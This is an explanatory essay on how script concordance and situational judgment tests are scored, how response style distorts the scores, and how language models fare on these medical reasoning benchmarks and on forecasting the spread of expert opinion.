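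More decisive answers also need more decisive facts. In one of the school's sample questions, the proposed diagnosis is Graves' disease, which makes the thyroid gland overactive, and the new information is a normal level of the hormone that regulates the thyroid. Anyone who remembers that this hormone is usually very low in Graves' disease can answer it. It's a good exam question, but it tests knowledge more than judgment under uncertainty.

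The school addresses the objection about logical inconsistency separately. It discards or rewrites the 20 to 30% of its questions that divide the panel or produce an isolated outlier, which makes the key more coherent, but only by removing the contested items.

### Changing how answers count

The alternative is to keep the questions and change the scoring. The four examinees from the invented test would score as follows under some of the methods described earlier. On the three-point scale, the guesser picks at random from "less", "no change" and "more".

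| Examinee | Aggregate, five points | Single best answer | Distance to mode | Aggregate, three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 72% | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| Random guessing | 43% | 20% | 67% | 55% |
| Right direction, extreme | 37% | 0% | 67% | 93% |
| Right direction, moderate | 93% | 67% | 92% | 93% |

Distance scoring makes answering 0 even safer, because the middle of the scale is never far from the mode, though Bland and colleagues' complaint about near misses might seem to favour this method. The three-point scale does much better because it gives the same score to the two examinees who judged every direction correctly and removes most of the advantage that always answering 0 has over guessing.

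The weakness of a three-point scale is that guessing scores higher. Lubarsky and colleagues recommend keeping five points because random guessers in their simulations scored between 43.7% and 53.8% with three points, compared with 35.8% to 42.6% with five. A higher pass mark could partly correct for this, but it can't restore the information lost by merging the points. The three-point scale also doesn't fix the inconsistency in the key, which still gives credit for both "less likely" and "more likely".

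Researchers on situational judgment tests have been dealing with response style for longer. These tests, which employers and universities use in selection, describe a difficult situation and ask candidates to judge possible responses to it, often by rating them on a scale. That makes them closer than the script concordance test to a test of AI conduct, but they have the same weakness. In *Threats to the operational use of situational judgment tests*, Cullen, Sackett and Lievens (2006) studied two tests developed for college admissions and found that students could raise their scores on one by more than a standard deviation just by avoiding extreme responses.

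One correction is to standardise each person's use of the scale. McDaniel and colleagues examined it in *Toward an understanding of situational judgment item validity and group differences* (2011). The scorer subtracts a person's average rating from each of her ratings and divides by their standard deviation:

standardised answer = (answer - person's mean) / person's standard deviation

In the invented test, the extreme examinee's answers of -2, +2 and +2 become -1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. The moderate examinee's answers of -1, +1 and +1 become the same numbers. If an examinee always answers 0, her answers have a standard deviation of zero, so the formula can't produce a score for her.

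Weng, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing the validity of situational judgment tests*, compared five ways of scoring answers against a consensus. Methods that controlled for extreme responding produced more valid scores, as judged by how well they related to measures outside the test. This is good evidence that a tendency to give extreme ratings is mostly noise, at least on these tests.

Response style also changes with the stakes. *Faking on a situational judgment test in a medical school selection setting* (De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers of 317 applicants who took the same test twice, once with low stakes and once with high stakes. The applicants gave more extreme answers when the stakes were high. Their scores rose only under scoring methods that controlled for response tendencies, so an examiner using an uncorrected score would have missed the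 faking. Under the other methods, the marks they gained by giving more desirable answers were presumably offset by the marks they lost by giving more extreme ones.

Standardising fits the script concordance test less neatly. Aggregate scoring gives credit only for the five labelled answers, so the examiner would have to switch to some form of distance scoring to mark a standardised answer such as 0.71. Subtracting the mean is also awkward because 0 means "no difference" on this scale. If someone answers 0, +1 and +2 to three questions, her +1 becomes 0 and her 0 becomes negative. Dividing by the spread without subtracting the mean would avoid the second problem.

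The more serious risk is that standardising could hide a real fault. A doctor who treats every mildly abnormal result as proof is dangerous, but after standardising she could look the same as a careful colleague. Her numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether she overrates evidence or just uses strong words. Asking her what she would do for the patient might help to distinguish the two.

### Asking for reasons

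An examiner could ask examinees to explain each answer in writing. Someone who answered 0 to everything would then have to explain 40 times why a fact was irrelevant, and the marker would soon notice. Written reasons also help with the inconsistent key. If one examinee says "less likely" and another says "more likely", the marker can credit the better argument, or both if each examinee has assumed something reasonable about the patient. Every other remedy either leaves such disagreements unresolved or removes the questions that produce them.

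Custers, though, doubts that markers could judge the reasons. He imagines a student who won't rule out a diagnosis because she gives it a 10% chance of being right, while most of the panel would rule it out. Her reasoning contains no obvious mistake. She may have the probability wrong, which only patient data could show, or she may use a different threshold for ruling out a diagnosis. When Wan and colleagues had students write down their reasoning, it nearly always matched the credit the students earned, but the researchers had already removed the questions that divided the panel.

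Custers also objects that the panellists don't have to defend their answers, so a student who sides with the minority never finds out why she lost marks. He regards the scoring as a milder version of the fallacy that something is true because most people believe it. That criticism is fairer on questions of values than on factual ones. He would use the test for teaching, or even for a friendly competition, but not in exams that count.

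*Evaluating factors that impact scoring an open response situational judgment test* (2025) raises the concern that assessors' beliefs, experiences and cultural backgrounds also affect how they mark written answers. That would be another source of error besides the ones Lineberry and colleagues accused researchers of ignoring, and neither better questions nor a different scale would reduce it. To find out how reliable the scores are, an examiner would have to test the same people twice, score them against two separate panels and have more than one marker read each explanation.

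## How have language models done on these tests?

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 script concordance questions in the journal NEJM AI. They drew the questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, so the models had probably not seen most of the answers in training. An earlier preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, gives scores for four models. The journal version covers ten, and five of its scores appear in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*

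| Model | Reasoning model? | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | – | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.8% | – |
| o1-preview | Yes | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | – | 55.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 54.4% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | – | 52.1% |

Three of the four reasoning models scored below GPT-4o on these tests. Developers train such models to work through a problem at length before answering, which does help on most medical benchmarks.

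Each score has a margin of 1.2 to 1.4 points. PcMED Project calls this a standard deviation, but credit on individual questions must vary far more than that, so the margin is almost certainly the standard error of the average. If so, o3's lead of 3.9 points over GPT-4o is a little more than two standard errors of the difference, and GPT-4o's lead of 11.8 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview is much too large to be due to chance.

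The preprint describes these scores as markedly lower than the models' usual results on medical multiple-choice tests. They are lower, but the percentages aren't directly comparable. An excellent doctor can get 100% on a multiple-choice exam, whereas the experts whose answers are used to score a concordance test typically average about 77% on it. A score of 67.8% is therefore about nine points below a typical expert's.

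### The comparison with physicians

The benchmark's human results come from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to the preprint, the models matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

Popular accounts disagree about how the models compare with medical students. Pittman wrote in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* that the models outperformed students. *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, for which McCoy gave an interview to the student newspaper The Gateway, puts the models level with first-year or second-year students and below senior students. Each account could be right about some of the ten datasets.

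The human totals combine people from all ten datasets, while a model's overall score covers the whole benchmark, so comparing them can mislead. Suppose a model scores 75% on an easy test and 55% on a hard one, for an average of 65%. Students score 70% and 50%, but nine in ten of them took only the easy test, so their pooled average is 68%. The model then ranks below the students overall despite scoring higher on both tests. The preprint's statement about students seems to rest on exam-by-exam comparisons, which avoid this problem and deserve more weight than any single ranking of models and people.

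The attending physicians' lead is harder to interpret because the preprint's abstract doesn't specify whether the 300 physicians included the panellists, or whether the researchers removed each panellist's own vote before scoring that person. In the bilingual care test described earlier, counting panellists' own votes raised their scores by 5.7 points. If the attending physicians averaged a typical 76.6% and got a similar boost, correcting for it would shrink their lead over o3 from about nine points to about three. These figures are borrowed, so the real effect could be smaller or larger. But after the correction, the best model of 2025 could turn out to be close to the experts rather than clearly worse.

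Physicians may also have the advantage of knowing local practice, which differs between the countries the datasets come from. If a model's answer assumes that a scan is available within the hour, but the panel works where getting one takes a week, the model can lose marks without having reasoned badly.

### Overconfidence or answering style?

McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the models' difficulty with these tests to overconfidence. In a passage that PcMED Project quotes, they describe models "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts" and failing to recognise when new information should leave a hypothesis unchanged.

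Rating relevant findings too strongly and giving weight to irrelevant ones are separate faults. A model could overrate every relevant finding but correctly ignore irrelevant ones, or it could give a little weight to everything and never choose a rating near either end of the scale. There is better evidence for the second fault.

According to The Gateway, about 30% of the questions contained red herrings, facts that should not have changed the diagnosis. The human clinicians recognised and ignored them, but the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time. If a model lost half a mark for each of these mistakes (an assumed figure), its score would fall by 13.5 percentage points (0.30 × 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.135), which is more than the gap between o3's score and a typical expert's.

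A preference for strong answers would not easily explain that, because even "slightly more likely" is wrong when nothing has changed. ICT&health's *Study* (2025) reports that the models tried to justify the irrelevant facts instead of dismissing them, often with confident but incorrect reasoning. This suggests that the models were making real errors about medicine.

The comparison with human clinicians may be partly circular. If the researchers identified red herrings by the panel's modal answer, then most panellists answered 0 on those questions by definition. Students and residents are the better comparison because their answers were not used to set the key. Custers's point that very few facts leave a probability exactly unchanged also applies. An answer of +1 because an old skin operation shifts the odds very slightly is pedantic, and a count of non-zero answers would treat it the same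 as an answer of +2.

The claim about extreme answers is much harder to assess from the scores. Because aggregate scoring tends to penalise strong answers, a model that answers strongly but in the right direction for every finding could get the same total as one that gets the medicine wrong.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the new fact bears on the hypothesis in 70. On each of these, two of the ten panellists answer 0, five give the mild answer in the correct direction and three give the strong one. In the other 30, the fact is irrelevant, and eight panellists answer 0, one answers -1 and one +1.

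Models A and B each answer -1 or +1 to 27 of the 30 irrelevant facts and 0 to the other three. On the 70 relevant facts, model A always gets the direction right but gives only strong answers. Model B gives only mild answers but gets the direction wrong 28 times.

| Examinee | Aggregate, five points | Aggregate, three points | Correct direction on relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48% | 76% | 100% |
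| Model B | 48% | 48% | 60% |
| Always 0 | 58% | 48% | 0% |
| Panellists' average | 78% | 84% | 80% |

On the usual five-point scale, the two models tie, and both score lower than an examinee who answers without reading the questions. On the three-point scale, model A gains 28 points and model B gains none. Model A now loses marks only on the irrelevant facts. Counting how often each model gets the direction right separates them just as clearly.

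Standardising each examinee's use of the scale would also help. If an examiner shrinks model A's answers until their typical size (the root mean square) matches the panel's, its strong answers of 2 become about 1.3, close to the panel's average of 1.1 on those questions. Rescaling doesn't change an answer's direction, so model B's answers in the wrong direction would still be wrong.

If McCoy and colleagues' models behave like model A on relevant facts, rescoring should close much of their gap with physicians and leave the red herrings as the main problem. If they behave like model B, the gap should stay about the same. PcMED Project's summary gives total scores and describes which answers the models favoured, but it doesn't report a rescoring. Rescoring would need only the models' recorded answers and the panels' votes.

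The most useful missing figure is the score for answering 0 to every question. The radiation oncology test provides a rough estimate. There, 0 was also the most common answer to about 30% of the questions, and answering 0 throughout earned 52.2%. If the new benchmark is similar, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 52.1% is no better than answering 0 every time, and DeepSeek R1 is only about three points ahead.

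Those models very probably know more medicine than their low totals suggest. They must have lost marks that a passive examinee would collect, because of how they handled irrelevant facts, how they used the ends of the scale, or both. But good judgment also requires weighing findings properly, so a model that can't do this has a real weakness.

An examiner could also reverse the scale to check whether a model's answer changes with the order of the options. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that option order affects models' answers to multiple-choice questions, especially for smaller models and Grok 4. If a model answers +2 when +2 comes last and -2 when -2 comes last, its answer depends on the option's position rather than on the patient's case.

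McCoy and colleagues are probably right, on the evidence so far, that the 2025 models gave too much weight to irrelevant details. It is still unclear whether the models also overrated relevant evidence or just used stronger words than the panel for the same judgment.

### Does reasoning make it worse?

The University of Alberta press release *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) says that some recent improvements in AI reasoning have made overconfidence worse. Pittman similarly quotes the journal article's finding that reasoning-tuned models "underused the 0 response". The PcMED Project suggests that training models to explain their thinking step by step may make them less flexible when a case is uncertain.

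The scores only partly support this. The best model, o3, is a reasoning model, and it beat o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model from the same company, by almost ten points. Models from different companies also differ in training data, size and much else, so comparing GPT-4o with DeepSeek R1 can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

A follow-up study changed only the prompt, which makes it a cleaner test. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, the public part of the concordance benchmark and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They compared an ordinary prompt with prompts that told the model to apply clinical reasoning strategies step by step.

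| Test | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| Script concordance | 77.7% | 74.7% |

The step-by-step prompt cut the error rate on MedQA almost in half but brought no visible gain on the concordance questions, where the score fell by three points, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 also gave more extreme ratings when it reasoned step by step, and the researchers concluded that it systematically overestimated the impact of new information.

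They also tried taking the most common of several sampled answers. This significantly improved the step-by-step scores on MedQA but had no meaningful effect on the concordance scores. Voting removes scattered mistakes but not consistent ones, so GPT-4.1's errors on the concordance questions were probably systematic. Voting can't distinguish a habit of using strong words from a tendency to overrate evidence, because both would produce systematic errors.

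The model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right, was substantially worse on the concordance questions than on MedQA. Step-by-step prompting improved calibration on both tests. It seems odd that the same prompt could make a model both more overconfident and better calibrated.

This is probably because "overconfidence" has two meanings here. An answer of +2 is a strong claim about the patient, but a model can make it hesitantly, for example by answering +2 on six attempts out of ten and +1 on the other four. Step-by-step prompting apparently made GPT-4.1's claims about patients stronger, while its confidence in its own answers became a better guide to whether they were right. Testing whether a model is safe to rely on requires measuring both the strength of its claims and how well its confidence predicts whether it is right.

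GPT-4.1 scored 77.7%, well above o3's 67.8% and about equal to a typical panel's average. This doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 matches physicians, because it answered only the public questions, which may be easier or have more lenient scoring keys. Physicians' scores on those questions would show whether it does.

### Newer models

All of these scores come from models that were current in 2024 or 2025. In 2026, Warner and colleagues tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19 medical benchmarks with checkable answers. The public concordance questions were part of that suite.

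The models were ranked by how often each beat the others, using a weighted average across the 19 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a win rate of 66%, GPT-5.1 second with 64%, and GPT-5.2 fifth with 62%. Results across the suite improved almost steadily with a bigger reasoning budget.

This is good evidence that newer models and longer reasoning help with medical questions in general, but the win rates don't isolate performance on script concordance. A model could rise in the ranking by getting better at calculations and licensing questions while still treating every red herring as a clue. A win rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison, so it can't be compared with o3's 67.8% or a physician's score.

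The mix of benchmarks matters because they vary so much in difficulty. The models averaged 78% on MedQA and under 24% on MedXpertQA, a harder test of specialist medicine. Warner and colleagues consider older medical suites saturated because they mostly test recall, which leading models have mastered. The script concordance test is attractive partly because it isn't saturated, but a low score is useful only if the examiner knows what causes it.

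### How models can beat physicians at diagnosis

By 2026, models were outperforming physicians on some tests with definite answers. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI in October 2026, describes one such study, which appeared in Science that month. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Microsoft had claimed a larger lead in 2025, when, according to ICT&health, it said the system was up to four times more accurate than doctors.

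The contrast with script concordance is sharper in a spring 2026 study, also in *Science*, in which Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 series. That series includes o1-preview, which scored only 58% on the concordance benchmark. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) reports on the part of the study that used 76 real emergency cases. According to the Science Media Centre, the model made the correct diagnosis 67% of the time at triage, when the least information was available, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians. Over 76 cases, that is about nine more correct diagnoses than one doctor and 13 more than the other.

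The difference in scoring explains part of this. A diagnostic test compares the final answer with what the patient turned out to have, while a concordance test compares each step of the reasoning with a panel's judgments. A reasoner can adjust too much in response to new information and still reach the correct diagnosis.

The arithmetic of evidence shows how. A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is under one diagnosis than under another. To update the odds between diagnoses A and B, a doctor multiplies them by the ratio for each new finding (assuming that the findings are independent):

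final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose the odds of diagnosis A start even and three findings have likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 1/4. A careful doctor multiplies these to get final odds of 1.5 to 1, which makes A 60% likely. A model that overreacts to every finding by squaring its ratio gets odds of 9 × 4 × 1/16 = 2.25, or 69%. Both choose A, so they get the same mark on a diagnostic test, but a concordance test might penalise the model on all three findings.

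When the odds start even, this kind of overreaction never changes which diagnosis is more likely, because squaring a positive number never moves it from one side of 1 to the other. It can still change what the doctor should do. If a risky treatment is worth giving only when A is at least 65% likely, the model would give it in a case where the careful doctor would wait.

Red herrings are more dangerous because they can also change the diagnosis. If two real findings have ratios of 2 and 1/3, the odds favour B by 3 to 2. A model that also treats an irrelevant detail as a finding with a ratio of 2 would favour A by 4 to 3. In a full case with many informative findings, one such mistake often won't change the final answer. Concordance questions isolate a single step, so other findings can't compensate for the mistake.

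The tests also require different skills. A model's wide knowledge helps most when it has to think of a rare disease or choose the next investigation, and MAI-DxO had to do both. A concordance question supplies the hypothesis and the finding, which removes much of that advantage. The physicians used for comparison also differ, since the generalists in Microsoft's study faced cases from across medicine, while concordance panels usually answer questions in or near their own field.

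Diagnostic studies also have scoring problems. In Brodeur and colleagues' most quoted comparison, a model scored 89% on questions about managing patients, against 34% for physicians. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that the marking scheme gave points for 22 items and deducted none for excessive or wrong tests. A model that lists everything would collect most of the points, which a doctor who gives a short, focused answer couldn't do.

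If that description is correct, the 55-point gap is weak evidence of who would manage patients better, because the marking rewarded long lists, much as aggregate scoring rewards moderate answers. The objection is weaker for the emergency results if each answer there was simply right or wrong, but it may apply to the study's 143 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes the model as succeeding on those cases by including the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities.

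Mass General Brigham researchers found the same split between early and late judgment in a single study, published in April 2026, that gave 21 models 29 cases in stages. The models were strong at naming the final diagnosis but weak at listing the plausible alternatives early on, when there was little evidence. Newer models generally did better, with overall scores rising from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for Grok 4 and GPT-5. Reasoning models outperformed the rest, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning training damages clinical judgment in general. The study also suggests that the weakness McCoy and colleagues found in 2025 was not purely a product of their scoring, because models had trouble with uncertainty on a test that didn't use a concordance scale.

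## Should a model give one answer or predict the spread of expert opinion?

In a script concordance test, the test-taker answers each question with one number. An examiner could also ask a language model to predict how the panel's answers will be distributed, and score that prediction against the panel's actual answers.

A panel's answers can be used to score three tasks: choosing well for the patient, naming the answer most panellists chose, and forecasting how the panellists split. One person can respond differently to each. A doctor who thinks her colleagues order too many scans may decide against a scan, expect most of them to order one, and predict a 70 to 30 split.

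Aggregate scoring rewards naming the most popular answer. On the invented vertigo question, two of the ten panellists answered -2, four answered -1, three answered 0 and one answered +1. The table compares what a model earns with how far its answers are from the panel's. The squared distance is the sum, over the five answers, of

(model's share - panel's share)²

| What the model does | Expected aggregate credit | Squared distance from the panel |
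|---|---|---|
| Always answers -1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Answers in the panel's exact proportions | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Gives all five answers equally often | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The model that puts all its probability on -1 gets full marks, although six of the ten panellists chose a different answer. The model that reproduces the panel's spread of answers exactly loses a quarter of a mark, as does any respondent who answers like the panel. It ties with the model that always answers 0, which is the furthest of the four from the panel.

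A model can't raise its expected credit by mixing its answers instead of always giving the panel's most common one. That credit is the average of the credits for the five answers, weighted by how often the model gives each, and an average can't exceed its largest item. The model therefore gets no extra credit for recognizing that the panel was badly split.

### Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts

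Weather forecasters had a similar problem long before medical educators did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters "playing the system", meaning that they announce whatever the scoring method favours instead of what they expect. His remedy was to have them state probabilities and to give each forecast a penalty:

quadratic penalty = sum over the possible outcomes of (forecast probability - outcome)²

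Here "outcome" is 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. The penalty runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for being certain of something that didn't happen. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another and gives a 30% chance of rain every time gets an average penalty of 0.42. One who is certain of dry weather every time is right on seven occasions but gets an average penalty of 0.60.

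This is a proper scoring rule, a rule under which a forecaster's expected score is best when it reports the probabilities it believes. If every other report does worse, the rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report that became a journal article in 2007, set out the general theory. Another strictly proper rule they describe is

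logarithmic score = log(forecast probability of the outcome that occurred)

An examiner can apply either rule to a panel by treating each panellist's answer as an outcome and averaging the results. On the vertigo question, a forecast that matches the panel has an average quadratic penalty of 0.70. A forecast that gives all five answers equal probability has a penalty of 0.80, and one that is certain of -1 has a penalty of 1.20. The increases of 0.10 and 0.50 equal the squared distances in the table, so only a forecast that matches the panel's split gets the lowest penalty.

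The logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence more heavily. With natural logarithms, the matching forecast averages -1.28 and the even one -1.61. Putting 96% on -1 and 1% on each other answer gives -2.78, and complete certainty about -1 gives minus infinity. With a small panel, one panellist who ticks the wrong box could ruin the score of an otherwise excellent forecast, so the quadratic rule is probably the better choice for a test of this kind.

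Single-best-answer scoring corresponds to Gneiting and Raftery's zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper because it gives the same marks to any forecast with the right mode, whether the forecast puts 41% or 100% there. If a model states a distribution and the examiner averages the aggregate credits over it, the result is their linear score divided by the modal answer's share of the panel. Gneiting and Raftery note that the linear score is improper because it encourages forecasters to overstate the mode's probability.

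The quadratic and logarithmic rules, like aggregate scoring, do not account for the order of the answers. Suppose one forecast for the vertigo panel is wrong only in placing one +1 vote at +2, and another is wrong only in placing one -2 vote at +2. Both have a squared distance of 0.02, though the second mistake is worse. A ranked version of the quadratic rule compares the forecast and actual shares of votes below each dividing point on the scale, and gives the two forecasts penalties of 0.01 and 0.04.

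### Why a forecast of opinion is not a decision

A forecast of expert opinion is scored against what the panel members think, whereas a weather forecast is scored against the weather. A proper scoring rule therefore only rewards a model for honestly reporting what it expects the panel to say. Lubarsky and colleagues' made-up panel got the half-hour vertigo attacks wrong, and the best possible forecast of that panel would predict the mistake in the right proportions.

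Asking for a forecast helps here because a model that has learned how long the attacks last can predict that most of the panel will answer +1 and still give -1 or -2 as its own answer. But the examiner then has to mark that answer against something other than the panel's votes, such as patient data or written reasons.

A forecast such as "20% of doctors would nearly rule this out and 40% would think it less likely" also doesn't specify which single treatment the patient should get. Predicting people's choices, judging what is right and deciding what to do are separate tasks in ethics too, and *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) treats them separately when studying language models.

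A small panel is also a noisy target for a forecast. If ten doctors come at random from a profession with exactly the vertigo panel's split, a model that knows the profession's split perfectly will still miss the panel's by an average squared distance of

(1 - sum of the squared shares) / number of panellists = 0.70 / 10 = 0.07

That noise is not much smaller than the even forecast's error of 0.10 in predicting the profession's spread of opinion. With 50 panellists, the noise falls to 0.014. It adds the same amount, on average, to every forecast's error, so a test with many questions can still rank forecasters correctly, but it can't show whether a forecast was good on one particular question.

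### What machine-learning researchers have tried

Researchers who train language models on human labels have the same difficulty as examiners. For decades they mostly took a majority vote among the annotators and treated it as the truth. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, introduced what is now the usual term, "human label variation", for plausible variation in annotation, as opposed to error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in a statistical model, with one term for what each annotator believes the right label is and another for how reliably the annotator expresses that belief.

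The Learning With Disagreements competition tests whether AI systems can predict such variation. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the distribution of labels on each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. The table shows results for the distribution task, where lower scores are better. The simple baseline predicts the most frequent distribution in the training data for every item.

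| What annotators judged | Annotators in the pool | Simple baseline | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in replies on social media | 506 | 0.518 | 0.422 |
| Sarcasm in conversation | 872 | 1.170 | 0.746 |
| Whether two questions are paraphrases | 4 | 3.231 | 0.983 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.595 | 0.233 |

The rows use different distance measures, so errors can be compared only within a row. The best systems cut the baseline's error by 61% and 70% where the same four people formed the whole pool, but only by 19% and 36% where hundreds of people took part. The annotators in the small pools had also explained their labels, and several systems used those explanations.

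The three top-ranked systems all predicted each annotator's labels and then added up the predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this by showing a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The winning system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), also used such examples. They improved its predictions a lot, but the annotators' age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference.

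Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether the systems could predict how new annotators would respond. This would matter in a test of professional judgment, because a model that had seen a panellist's earlier answers could learn that she avoids the ends of the scale and predict her answer without understanding the case.

The competition's choice of measure is also questionable. For the irony data, it used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, and each item had about five annotators. Suppose 10% of all readers would find a certain reply ironic. Five annotators will most likely all say no. The average error is then 0.24 for a forecast of 10% but only 0.20 for a forecast of 0%, so a system scores better by predicting no disagreement. Squared distance doesn't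 have this problem. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation method needs more thought, at least for ratings on a scale.

### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

The simplest way to get a spread of answers from a model is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. A researcher with access to the model's internals can read the probability it assigns to each option as the next token (the unit of text it produces). A third method is to ask the model for a forecast in words, such as "A: 25%, B: 75%".

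*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared versions of all three on models that are now old. The questions covered political opinions, values in different countries and interest in books, and the models had to match the answers of a given group, such as Democrats. For the sampling method, a model wrote 30 simulated answers in a single response. The figures are average total variation distances, where each distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

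| Model | Stated forecast | 30 simulated answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The raw token probabilities were less accurate than treating every option as equally likely, which gives an error of 0.363. Some of the error in the 30 simulated answers is unavoidable, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115.

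Meister and colleagues also calculated the distance for a respondent that puts all its weight on the answer the group actually chose most often. It was 0.71, almost twice as far off as the even forecast. The same respondent would get 100% under aggregate scoring.

A model's token probabilities can be wrong even when it has been given the correct distribution. In a toy experiment, Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were far from the stated bias, but the model's written forecasts and its sequences of 30 flips were much closer.

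*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared stated forecasts with repeated sampling in 120 pairs of otherwise identical set-ups. The models judged hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The stated forecast was closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of pairs on randomly selected items, and in 98.3% on items where the annotators were deeply split. But it was better at predicting the majority label in only 28.3% of pairs.

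The comparison puts sampling at a slight disadvantage, because in that condition Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely human label and drew ten answers. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would give the same label all ten times and so fail to predict any split in the human labels. The result still shows that naming the most common label and predicting the spread are different skills.

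One weakness of stated forecasts is that they depend heavily on the model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to predict how the choices of travellers, diners and shoppers would be distributed. Each model's most likely options quickly stabilised as they repeated the request. But when Llama models of different sizes forecast where the same air travellers would fly, they named the same top five destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. The choice of model affected the forecasts more than the wording of the prompt did.

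Even so, an examiner who wants a forecast of expert opinion should ask the model to state one. Repeated sampling is still useful for finding out what the model will do. If an assistant says that 30% of experts would refuse a request but refuses it in all 100 trials, both results are useful and neither can replace the other.

### How close the forecasts come

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, put 45 models through 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and economic choices. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human distribution, and 0 means no better than calling every option equally likely. The basic formula is

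score = 100 × (1 - model's distance from people / even forecast's distance from people)

On the vertigo question, a forecast that puts all its probability on -1 has a total variation distance of 0.6, while one that spreads it evenly across the answers has a distance of 0.3, so the first forecast would score -100. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored under 20, and ten scored below zero. Models predicted stated opinions and attitudes better than choices of action, including choices in moral dilemmas.

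Hu and colleagues also compared 13 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as human answers became more divided (r = -0.94). It reached zero at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is an even split, almost exactly the vertigo panel's level of disagreement, and became a loss above that.

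Their explanation is that a raw model learns to cover everything people write, whereas later training teaches it to concentrate on one response that gets a high reward. This is plausible, but the comparison changed the measurement method as well as the training. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the raw models and asked the tuned ones to state forecasts. Since stated forecasts suit tuned models better, the method probably didn't cause their worse performance on divided questions.

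Reasoning at length didn't help much either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it was given a reasoning budget. In Ni and colleagues' study, models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on items that deeply split the annotators. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did help, so reasoning itself isn't the problem. In a sample of outputs that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning-trained model's answers usually rested on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while the ordinary model's answers took people's different backgrounds into account.

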